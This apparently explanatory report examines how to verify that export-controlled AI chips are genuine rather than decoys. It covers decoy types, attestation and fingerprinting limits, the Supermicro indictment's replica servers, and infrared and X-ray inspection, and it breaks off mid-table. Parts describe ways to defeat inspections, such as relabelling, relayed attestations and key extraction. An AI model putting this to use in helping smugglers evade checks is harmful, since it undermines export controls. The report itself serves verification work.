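# Checking that a governed AI chip is genuine rather than a decoy

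## What a decoy chip is and what a check must show

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most of the accelerators behind today's large AI models are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China, and its officials want to know whether a chip sold to a customer in, say, Malaysia is still there. A decoy is anything the holder leaves in place of such a chip so that a check passes after the real chip has gone. It may be an empty box with the right label, a less powerful chip, or a device that forwards an inspector's questions to the real chip in another country.

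Governments care where these chips are because computing power limits who can train and run the most capable models. At the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters relied mainly on Nvidia's "Hopper" generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP wants the United States to keep the largest possible lead in computing power over China. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider international monitoring as a way to keep anyone from developing advanced models without authorization. Both aims depend on knowing that the chips on a list are actually installed in racks.

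Chips are being smuggled past the existing controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent is detected.

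### From the die to the server

The working part of a GPU is its die, a thin piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors on its die and 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), according to slides on the website of ALCF (2021), the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory. SMs are near-identical processing blocks that all work at once, so a GPU suits problems that split into thousands of similar small calculations. The SMs contain tensor cores, circuits that specialize in multiplying blocks of numbers and provide most of the speed that matters to AI. According to Nvidia, the A100 reaches 78 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers without its tensor cores and 312 trillion with them.

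Manufacturers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the die, inside the same sealed package, so that a fast die doesn't have to wait for data. Two products can differ only in their memory. The H100 and the H200 contain the same die, as IFP explains, but the H100 has five stacks of memory and the H200 has six of a newer type.

The package goes onto a circuit board that supplies power and connections. In large systems, eight GPUs share one baseboard and work as a group through direct links. The boards sit inside a server. Nvidia's DGX B200 server holds eight GPUs, two ordinary processors and two terabytes of ordinary memory in a case 44 centimeters high and 90 deep, and it draws up to 14.3 kilowatts. From the aisle of a data center, a visitor sees only closed metal boxes with labels.

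### Kinds of decoy

The cheapest decoy is a dummy that does not work at all, such as an empty server case with the right sticker. US prosecutors allege that smugglers staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection, according to a report on the indictment by CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. The dummy can also be a part inside the machine. In June 2026, a technician in China opened a $222 card sold as an RTX 4090, a high-end Nvidia gaming card, and found a plastic die with the correct model number and a manufacturing date code of 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (2026).

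A genuine board with its processor removed is harder to spot, because almost everything about it is real. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* describes an Asus card that looked fine from the outside but produced no picture. When a repair shop opened it, the processor and memory were missing. Workshops in China move those parts to custom boards, usually with more memory, and the stripped cards end up back on the used market. In another case, a customer bought a working 4090, removed the processor and memory, and returned the rest to the seller. Someone diverting governed chips could do the same, keeping the processor and presenting the board for inspection. Removing the parts would be simpler on a data-center GPU, because the HBM shares a package with the die and comes off with it.

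A decoy can be a weaker chip that still works. Someone who moves an H100 out of a data center could replace it with an H20, a cut-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to stay within earlier US export limits. The H20 starts up, runs programs, uses electricity and gives off heat. Forgers of gaming cards have tried something similar, so far without much success. *Almost perfect forgery*, from heise online, described an older RTX 3000-series processor falsely labeled as a 4090 and mounted on a real 4090 board, among memory chips that the forger had sanded and relabeled. In Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician*, three of the four cards turned out to be converted 3090s and 3080s. These forgeries might have passed a close visual inspection, but none of them ran, so switching them on would have exposed them.

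In a relay, the holder moves the real chip to another site and leaves behind a cheap computer with a network connection. When the verifier (the party that checks the chip) sends a question, the computer forwards it to the real chip and returns the chip's answer. The answer is genuine, so the verifier can detect the relay only from the extra travel time, and only if it measures that time precisely enough.

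### Identity, class, capability, presence

All of these decoys exploit the gap between what a check measures and what the verifier concludes from it. A check can establish any one of four facts about a chip without establishing the others. The chip's identity is which individual chip it is, the one that an exporter entered on a particular license. Its class is the model, such as H100 or A100. Its capability is what it can compute. Its presence is whether it is in the stated place.

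A serial number on a sticker is the simplest way to identify a device, and also the easiest to move to another one. According to an indictment quoted by CFO Dive, someone used a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers on servers and their boxes in order to pass a US Department of Commerce inspection. An official who reads such a label and finds the number in the export records has learned that the number is real, but the case could still be empty.

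Attestation uses cryptography instead of a sticker. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture and vouches for it with a chain of certificates. The chip then signs a report on its own firmware, which a verifier can check (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). A valid report is good evidence that one particular GPU took part in the exchange, but it contains no information about where that GPU is, so a relay can pass it along unchanged.

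A check that confirms a chip's class but not its identity can be fooled in a less obvious way. Suppose an inspector opens a server, tests the chip and finds a real H100 with the right amount of memory and the right speed. The chip passes on class, capability and presence. But the *registered* H100 may be abroad, and the one tested may be on loan from a data center that was inspected last week. If inspectors cannot tell one H100 from another, a single truckload of real chips can stand in for many missing ones, as long as the inspections fall on different days. A fingerprint, a measurement of the small manufacturing differences between chips of one model, is meant to prevent this.

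A benchmark shows that the hardware behind the connector did the work in the time allowed, but that hardware may be several weaker chips rather than one chip of the claimed class. Seven H20s together have slightly more peak 16-bit speed than one H100, so completing a task that splits cleanly across chips does not prove that an H100 did it.

Counting chips is a rough check that they are present. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A count like this can reveal a shortfall, but it can't show where the rest went or detect that a box is empty.

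The distinction matters for legislation now before the US Congress. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills under consideration in November 2026 for the annual defense bill, would require a way of tracking exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed the options in the draft as facility inspections, company attestations and "ping-based" location signals from the chip. The text that a House committee passed, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), asks for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Any one of the options would satisfy it, but they are far from equivalent. A company attestation is a firm's own assurance, not the chip's cryptographic signature, which is also called an attestation, and by itself it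 establishes none of the four facts. A ping puts an upper limit on the distance to whatever replied. An inspection that goes beyond reading labels can in principle cover all four.

### How far a substitute falls short

How easily a capability test exposes a weaker substitute depends on which specification it measures. The A100, H100 and H200 figures below come from Nvidia's product pages, and the H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The B200 figures are one eighth of those Nvidia publishes for its eight-GPU HGX board and DGX server. All speeds are without sparsity, a mode that skips zeros. Nvidia often quotes speeds with sparsity, which are twice as high.

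| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| H100 | 990 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 990 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B200 | 2,250 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's computing speed, but more memory, faster memory and the same link. A verifier who filled the memory of a supposed H100, or timed how fast data moved through it, would not notice that it was an H20. A timed run of heavy multiplication would reveal the difference at once. Memory size can't distinguish an A100 from an H100, since both have 80 GB, but computing speed can, because it differs by a factor of three.

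The H100 and H200 are the reverse case, since they have the same rated speed and differ only in memory. A test of whether a chip can do what an H200 does therefore has to test memory. To catch all the likely substitutes, a verifier needs to measure speed and memory together, which also makes the test harder to pass with a mixture of parts.

Genuine chips run below their peak figures, and their performance varies. Nvidia sells the H100 in a second version, the H100 NVL, with 94 GB of memory and about 16 percent less 16-bit speed. Operators can also lower the power limit on either version for legitimate reasons, such as saving electricity, which slows the chip.

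### Two ways to be wrong

A check can pass a decoy, which is a false acceptance, or fail a genuine chip, which is a false rejection. Usually the verifier can reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other. If the pass mark for an H100 is 95 percent of its peak speed, many genuine H100s will fail, but if it is 30 percent, an A100 will barely pass.

Fingerprints show the trade-off well, because the decoy may be another chip of the same model. Tee and Happel ran a timing test repeatedly on 24 H200s and measured how far apart the results were. Results from the same chip were generally closer together than results from different chips, but occasionally a chip's result was far from its own earlier ones. A verifier who requires a close match will reject the genuine chip in those cases, while accepting looser matches makes it easier for a different chip to pass. A single run identified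 the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised that to 100 percent.

Repeating a check can reduce false alarms, but it also gives an impostor more chances to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that one run wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine chips and wrongly accepts 0.1 percent of impostors. In a data center with 10,000 genuine chips, a single round raises about 100 false alarms, more than an inspection team could sensibly investigate. If a chip passes when either of two runs matches, a genuine chip is rejected only if it fails both. If those failures are independent, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about one false alarm across the data center. However, an impostor gets two attempts, so its chance of passing rises from 0.1 to about 0.2 percent. The failures of a genuine chip may also not be independent, since a chip that failed the first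 run because it was hot may still be hot during the second.

A published false-acceptance rate covers only the impostors that researchers tried, usually other chips of the same kind. A prover, the party that holds the chip and may cheat, can study the test before choosing or building a decoy. An error rate from 24 ordinary H200s is therefore weak evidence of whether the test would catch a machine designed to imitate one of them. Tee and Happel accept this, and say that showing nobody can simulate a chip quickly enough would take repeated rounds of attack and repair.

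### Who holds the chip

The prover can be almost anyone. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions ranges from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro with about 80,000, with brokers and cloud companies in between. Most of these allegations have not been proven in court. A state could also be the prover, either through a front company or openly as a party to an agreement on AI.

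All of these people have physical possession of the chips. Even a reseller with no technical skill can swap labels, open boxes and choose what inspectors see. Advance warning helps them a great deal. Rehman, a blogger and not a lawyer, objects that the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" audits, and points out that nuclear inspections have to be random or at short notice because otherwise the site can move things before the inspectors arrive. A data center operator can do more than a reseller, since it runs both the software that reports what hardware is installed and the network that carries the verifier's questions. Moving a processor from one board to another is routine work for repair shops.

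Nvidia designed its security features against an attacker who, in the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, may control the host computer, tamper with traffic to the GPU, try to load altered firmware, or remove the GPU. The threat model excludes opening the chip's package to probe the inside, on the grounds that this is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. Tee and Happel take this attack more seriously. They say an attacker could extract the secret key with laser scanning microscopes or focused ion beams, which cut and rewire circuits at microscopic scale. A decoy with a copy of that key could sign attestations itself, without a relay, so no delay would reveal it.

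Extracting a GPU's key to make a decoy helps a smuggler only if the GPU still works afterward, since a destroyed GPU isn't worth smuggling. Every GPU has its own key, so the extraction must succeed on each one the smuggler wants to move. That is hopeless for a reseller with a few hundred chips, but a state laboratory could practice on broken GPUs until most of the working ones survived the process.

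## The dummy servers shown to auditors in 2025

The best-documented attempt to get decoys past a chip inspection is described in an indictment that a federal court in Manhattan unsealed in March 2026. It charges three men with ties to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to send servers with controlled Nvidia GPUs to China without a license, and of hiding this by showing replicas to inspectors.

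Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large, so most of the details below remain allegations. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the scheme deceived the company too.

### From purchase order to unmarked box

The Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes the route. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm there repacked them in unmarked boxes to be sent to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives also produced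 false records naming Company-1 as the end user, because Supermicro's own staff had to approve each allocation of servers.

Freifeld (2026) reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that the indictment covers three of Nvidia's controlled GPUs, the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that the company became one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers.

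The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, though that headline treats all of it as smuggled. The only amount prosecutors say reached China in a stated period is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. They are vaguer about the number of machines. In the Justice Department's release, the head of the FBI's New York office mentions "hundreds of servers". In the release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the same official instead mentions "significant quantities". Both releases put the number of replicas in the thousands.

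### The company's audit in August

Supermicro's compliance team, which was meant to keep the company within export law, became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, an analysis that draws on the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly agreed with Company-1's executives on who would have access to what during the audits, and found a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

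The leases were meant to show that the customer had somewhere to run the servers. This was worth checking, because 2,000 eight-GPU B200 servers at 14.3 kilowatts each would need nearly 30 megawatts before cooling, and few companies have that much capacity to spare. But a lease was weak evidence, since the customer and a cooperative landlord can write one between them. Electricity bills or a letter from the power company would have been harder to forge and would have shown whether anyone was running the machines.

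Prosecutors say the defendants filled Company-1's rented warehouse with non-working replicas of Supermicro servers for the August 2025 audit. They brought in a crew to set up the replicas and arranged the crew's meals and vans (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*). The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China.

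By counting servers, the auditors would have noticed an empty room but could not have detected a room full of replicas. The Justice Department's published photographs of the staged warehouse have the same weakness, because a good replica looks like a real server in a photograph. In the terms used earlier, the audit established the presence of the cases, but not the presence, identity, class or capability of any chip.

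One auditor was absent and staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia, according to EconoTimes. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* places this absence at a separate inspection and quotes prosecutors' description of the man as "offsite, entertaining himself at the front company's expense". Better measurements don't help if the person taking them is working for the people being inspected. David Rybicki, a white-collar defense lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, called the scheme "pretty sophisticated" and noted that the company's compliance function had apparently not detected it.

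### The Commerce Department's visit in December

The US government also conducts post-shipment verifications, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, scheduled one for Company-1's purchases in December 2025.

Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for the inspection by reusing some of the August replicas. They took the replicas out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the replicas, and packed everything back into Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection. Sun allegedly also answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

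Prosecutors have described these preparations in more detail than the visit itself. The preparations show that Sun expected the officials to read serial numbers, ask questions and probably open some of the boxes, but he evidently did not expect them to plug anything in.

A hair dryer was enough because warm air softens the adhesive, so a sticker comes off in one piece and sticks again elsewhere, and nothing ties its number to the GPUs inside the case. The relabeling suggests that the officials had a list of particular numbers to find, since replicas that had already been through one audit would not have needed new labels if any Supermicro label had been good enough. Checking numbers against a list is stricter than counting servers, but in this case the holder got around it with an evening's work.

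Sun also knew when the visit would happen, so he could prepare the night before. The goods were in boxes in a warehouse, an ordinary place for new servers waiting for a data center, so nobody had to explain why the machines weren't running.

Press accounts differ on some details. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the labels came off the real machines, while the Justice Department says only that the men removed stickers and attached them to the boxes and replicas. The Next Web reported that they used heat guns, not a hair dryer. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, wrote that the defendants used the replicas again "to fool" the Commerce Department. The Justice Department says, more cautiously, that they staged the replicas "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. Prosecutors have not said that the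 inspector believed what they saw, and they brought charges three months later. The August audit counts as a false acceptance, at least in its tally of servers. The December visit may have been another, or it may have helped to expose the scheme.

### What Sun has admitted

The court docket shows that Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, as Freifeld reported. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment contained only the first three. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, five weeks after the plea, and says it requires Sun to give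 information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

A defendant who pleads guilty admits the crimes charged, but not necessarily every detail in the indictment. Sun has admitted that there was a conspiracy and that he took part. His plea does not bind Liaw or prove that Liaw directed the scheme. Liaw's next court date is May 3, 2027, and the court will sentence Sun on September 8. If Sun testifies for the prosecution before he is sentenced, Liaw's lawyers will certainly point out that his own sentence is undecided.

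Supermicro said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. It also dismissed several employees, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*.

### Other cases, and the new license rule

Staged inspections seem to be rare in the court record so far. EconoTimes surveyed five federal prosecutions over Nvidia equipment and describes replicas only in the Supermicro case. The other schemes mostly relied on paperwork. In Los Angeles, prosecutors describe shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that needed no license at the time, so the documents looked valid when the goods left. In Tampa, they allege that the buyer on record was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal.

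In the Supermicro case, worthless boxes were supposed to look like controlled chips. A Houston warehouse allegedly disguised real GPUs instead, replacing Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist, so that the chips would not be stopped at the border. A Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty to smuggling, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

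In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a later chip than the B200, had entered China.

In one American case a check did stop the sale. According to a Department of Justice release about three defendants, one of them, a man named English, ordered servers in October 2023, supposedly for a customer in Thailand. Early in 2024 the company that made the chips for 600 of the servers tried to verify the customer and could not, and the purchase fell through. That April he tried to order 500 more for a second Thai company and signed a certificate that it was the end user, but that deal also failed. The chip maker checked the buyer before anything shipped, when it could still refuse to sell. Supermicro's auditors reached Company-1's warehouse too late to prevent a diversion and could at best have discovered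 that the servers were missing.

New American rules move more of the checking to that earlier point. On November 16, 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Officials would have to approve a sale to a firm like Company-1 in one of those countries, so the seller could no longer ship on the strength of its own paperwork. The exemption leaves a gap because a front company can also be American, like Janford Realtor. A license also only permits a seller to ship a server to an address, so someone still has to go there afterward to check what arrived.

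### What switching the servers on would have shown

Prosecutors describe the replicas as non-working, so switching on any one of them would have exposed it. The inspector would need to choose the machine, because a holder allowed to choose could present a real server. A later section covers how many machines to sample. Opening the case might also have exposed a replica, depending on what was inside, and inspectors can examine a chip without unsealing it.

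Power is the main practical difficulty. At full load, an AI server needs much more power than an ordinary wall socket can supply, and a storage warehouse may not have a heavier supply. Inspectors could bring a generator, take a few servers to a nearby data center, or refuse to verify equipment until the buyer installs it. Refusing is simplest for the inspectors, but it leaves the servers unchecked until they are installed, and prosecutors say that half a billion dollars' worth of servers left for China within weeks.

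A power-on test would also push smugglers toward better decoys. The cheapest is a replica with an ordinary computer inside, which starts up, spins its fans and shows a screen listing eight H100s. It would fool only an inspector who trusts the screen, since running heavy arithmetic on it with their own software would expose it immediately.

A server full of H20s is harder to detect because the holder can alter the software to report them as H100s. The inspector would also have to time the arithmetic.

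Borrowed H100 servers would pass that test too. Once a server is running, though, the inspector can ask each GPU for a signed attestation instead of reading a sticker, so moving stickers with a hair dryer would not work. The inspector would need records of which GPU went into which server, and a relay could still fetch the attestation from the missing GPU in China.

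## Infrared, X-ray and visual inspection of chip packages

A relay works because the inspector accepts an answer that arrives through a cable. Physical inspection doesn't rely on anything the chip reports about itself. Inspectors can look at the chip, weigh it, take electrical measurements, photograph its insides and finally cut it open. Because they are in the room with the hardware, they know it is present for as long as they stay, but they still have to work out which chip it is and whether it still works.

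### Under the heat sink

An inspector who takes the cover off a server can see immediately whether the case is empty. If it isn't, heat sinks or cold plates cover the GPUs, and the inspector has to unscrew at least one to see the chip. ServeTheHome's *Checking out the NVIDIA H100 in Our First Look at Hopper* (2022) describes a central die with six smaller packages around it, five of them working memory stacks and the sixth for structural support. The die measures 814 square millimeters, near the limit of what chip-printing machines can produce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Hopper H100 SXM5 Pictured*. Around it is power circuitry with 32 high-current inductors. Anyone with a good photograph of a real H100 can compare these distinctive features on the spot, and removing the heat sink carefully leaves the chip intact.

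Most of these features remain when the processor is gone. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus followed the trade across Asia and found Chinese repair shops salvaging processors from the dead boards of banned GPUs. It also spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who buys video cards, strips them and ships only the GPUs to Chinese companies. Stripped boards are cheap. TechRadar's *Broken and GPU-less RTX 4090s are being sold secondhand by scammers* reports that scammers pay around $200 for used RTX 4090s sold for parts.

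A board's decorative lights can come on even when its GPU is missing. This happened to a buyer in Hong Kong who installed a used RTX 4090 that also lacked several memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hong Kong RTX 4090 buyer shocked as purchase lacked GPU and VRAM*.

With the heat sink off, a missing processor leaves an obvious gap, so a forger has to fill it. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* describes a relabeled card of the kind mentioned earlier, with laser-engraved markings. The part numbers and logos were right, and the sealing compound around the processor was in place but slightly too dark. Under a microscope, the repairer noticed a disturbed solder pad and signs of grinding on the memory chips. He also compared the processor with a real one and found that the tiny capacitors around its edge followed the layout of the older RTX 3080. TechSpot's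 *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* reports that the technician identified the fakes among the four cards described earlier by a wrongly colored substrate (the small circuit board under the die) and a loose metal frame.

Markings are weaker evidence than layout because a laser can copy text in an afternoon, while moving the capacitors requires a different substrate. Both can indicate only the type of chip, not the individual chip, and a careful forger who starts with the right substrate can fake them.

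### Weight, power and heat

Weighing a server is quick and harmless, and it catches an empty case. But nearly all the weight of an AI server is metal in the frame, heat sinks and power supplies. The silicon in an H100's die weighs less than two grams, so a scale big enough for the server cannot detect that it is missing. A smuggler can also fool the scale just by adding steel.

Power draw is harder to fake with scrap. A running H100 can draw 700 watts, and the B200 server described earlier can draw up to 14.3 kilowatts. An inspector can clamp a meter around the supply cable and get a reading in seconds without touching a chip. The reading shows only that something in the box is using that much power, and ten household fan heaters could use as much. Measuring the warm air or the coolant adds little, since practically all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat.

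The test improves if the inspector chooses a computation and watches the power rise and fall with it. A heater imitating the chip's power draw then needs a controller that follows the computation, which is easy if a weaker chip in the same box is running it. Finer electrical measurements are harder to fake. Testers look for counterfeit parts by comparing their leakage current, timing and voltages with those of trusted samples. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes this method as faster than imaging and potentially harmless to the chip. It suits a buyer screening parts from a doubtful supplier, but a holder who controls the power cable can put anything between the meter and the chip.

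### Seeing through silicon

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer in Singapore, wanted owners to be able to check the chips they actually use, cheaply and without damage. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) explains that he distrusts labels because he once dissolved the packages of memory cards all labeled as the same Kingston 2 GB model and found very different chips inside.

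IRIS works because silicon lets some infrared light through. Silicon absorbs a particle of light only if the particle carries enough energy to free an electron, about 1.1 electronvolts. Particles of visible light carry more than that, so silicon is opaque to them and looks like a dull mirror. Infrared light with a wavelength beyond about 1,100 nanometers has less energy per particle and passes through. Silicon becomes transparent gradually between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometers.

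Camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they lose sensitivity over the same range of wavelengths in which the chip becomes transparent. Huang uses wavelengths that partly pass through the chip and that the sensor can still detect. At 1,000 nanometers, a sensor keeps about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and 0.3 millimeters of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light, so the picture is roughly a hundred times dimmer than one taken in visible light. A bright lamp and an exposure of several seconds compensate for this. Huang removed the infrared-blocking filter from an ordinary digital camera and lit the chips with two small 1,070-nanometer LEDs.

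Many modern chips sit face down on their circuit board, with the plain back of the silicon facing up. Infrared light enters through the back, reflects off the metal layer nearest the transistors and returns to the camera. Huang photographed two chips this way while they were soldered to boards. In his picture of the BCM5976, a touchscreen controller from older iPhones that is 3.9 millimeters wide, each pixel covered about 1.7 micrometers. For the Armada610, a processor with an 8-millimeter die, each pixel covered 1.9 micrometers, or 1.1 in a close-up, which is near the resolution limit for that wavelength.

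At that scale, memory blocks, input and output circuits and areas of logic are clearly visible, but single logic gates are too small to see. A gate made in a 28-nanometer process is only about 0.8 micrometers tall. Huang expects that one could tell the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on chips from the newest processes.

He has since automated the method. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* on his blog, bunniestudios, his machine images a whole chip in minutes, taking seconds per square millimeter. It has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on an old 130-nanometer chip and can put an upper limit on the number at 22 nanometers. Huang's slides for a 2024 talk, *IRIS*, put the cost of a manual setup at under €300 and the automatic one at about €5,000.

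Huang also had a chip, the Baochip-1x, built for this purpose. It is made in a 22-nanometer process and has a polished back so that buyers can photograph its circuits, as Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.10.0 Introducing Baochip-1x Support* explains. In May 2026, in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, Huang showed that the memory blocks visible on the chip matched the published design. He argues that without such a picture, someone could hide several kilobytes of extra memory, and that even with one, a determined attacker might still hide a few dozen bytes.

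Huang looks for a small malicious change to an otherwise correct chip. Detecting a decoy is easier, because a substitute die from another model has a different floor plan throughout. Grinding off the old markings would not help the forger, and the scratches would probably blur the image enough to arouse suspicion.

### What changes on an AI accelerator

The H100 is fairly well suited to infrared imaging. It has no lid, so removing the heat sink and thermal paste exposes the back of the die. According to Huang's slides, the method needs lightly doped silicon (silicon with few added impurities), such as that used by TSMC, which makes the H100 for Nvidia. TechPowerUp reported that the photographer Fritzchens Fritz, whose work helped inspire IRIS, has taken infrared pictures of Nvidia's large GA102 gaming die.

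Large chips take longer to image, but their size doesn't prevent inspection. Huang's blog gives a rate of seconds per square millimeter, which suggests about an hour for an H100. His slides allow up to ten seconds per image, and he needs a few hundred images to cover a couple of dozen square millimeters, so at that limit an H100 would take most of a day. A few coarse pictures should be enough to tell one model from another. The inspector also needs a picture of a genuine chip for comparison, either from Nvidia or from a chip bought openly.

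Newer chips are harder to inspect with infrared. Nvidia's Rubin generation has a metal lid, with a layer of indium or graphene between it and the silicon, and infrared cannot pass through the metal. Some cloud companies are considering removing the lids for better cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*. But a Rubin package without its lid is more likely to crack at the bridges between its two dies, and some Hopper GPUs cracked under certain liquid coolers. No operator would want an inspector to remove the lid from a chip in a working machine. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Liquid Cooling Revolution* (2025) predicts a different kind of lid, with cooling channels inside it. Huang has also said that IRIS cannot work on chips that receive their power through the back, because that puts metal in the way. The H100 and B200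 do not receive power this way.

Even on a bare H100, infrared inspection covers only part of the package. The die and its memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Light that reflects off the die's metal doesn't reach the interposer. In a memory stack, which is a pile of thin chips, the light would reflect off the metal in the top chip.

A correct image of the die also does not establish how capable the chip is. The H20 is a Hopper die with many of its cores disabled, and disabling them does not alter the metal at a scale infrared can resolve. The H100 and H200 share one die, so their dies would look identical too.

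A wealthy forger could manufacture a piece of silicon that has no working transistors but whose metal pattern looks genuine at a resolution of one micrometer. Huang estimates that producing a modified network chip on an older process would cost under $300,000 up front. A lookalike the size of an H100 might cost much more, but a state could afford it.

### X-rays, from the lid to the bumps

X-rays pass through a package's lid and reach the stacked memory. Ordinary X-ray images, like those taken at airport security, show the outline of a die and its connections, but not its circuits, because silicon is almost transparent to X-rays. Computed tomography (CT) combines many images taken from different angles into a 3D model that shows the layers separately.

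The closest published example to a modern accelerator is a scan of an Nvidia Tesla P100, an older data-center GPU with the same kind of construction as the H100. Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, scanned it at resolutions of 1.28 and 0.7 micrometers. The scans showed the solder bumps and the vertical connections through the interposer, but not the fine wiring inside the interposer. Package size is one limit on resolution, because a wide package must sit farther from the X-ray source to have room to turn. For a simulated production line with the source 15 centimeters away, the team calculated a resolution of only about 7 micrometers. Dreier and Hållstedt show laminography, a scan geometry suited to flat samples, on the eight-layer memory stack of a GPU.

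Scanning in finer detail takes much longer, as the published scans below show. They come from Comet's *High-Resolution 3D X-ray Inspection for Advanced Packaging* (slides from a meeting of the engineering society IEEE, 2024); Fonseca, Levine and colleagues' *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026); and Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*.

| Source | Sample | Voxel size or resolution | Time |
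|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Overview of an HBM stack | 2.6 µm | 30 seconds |
| Comet | Detail of the same stack | 0.6 µm | 75 minutes |
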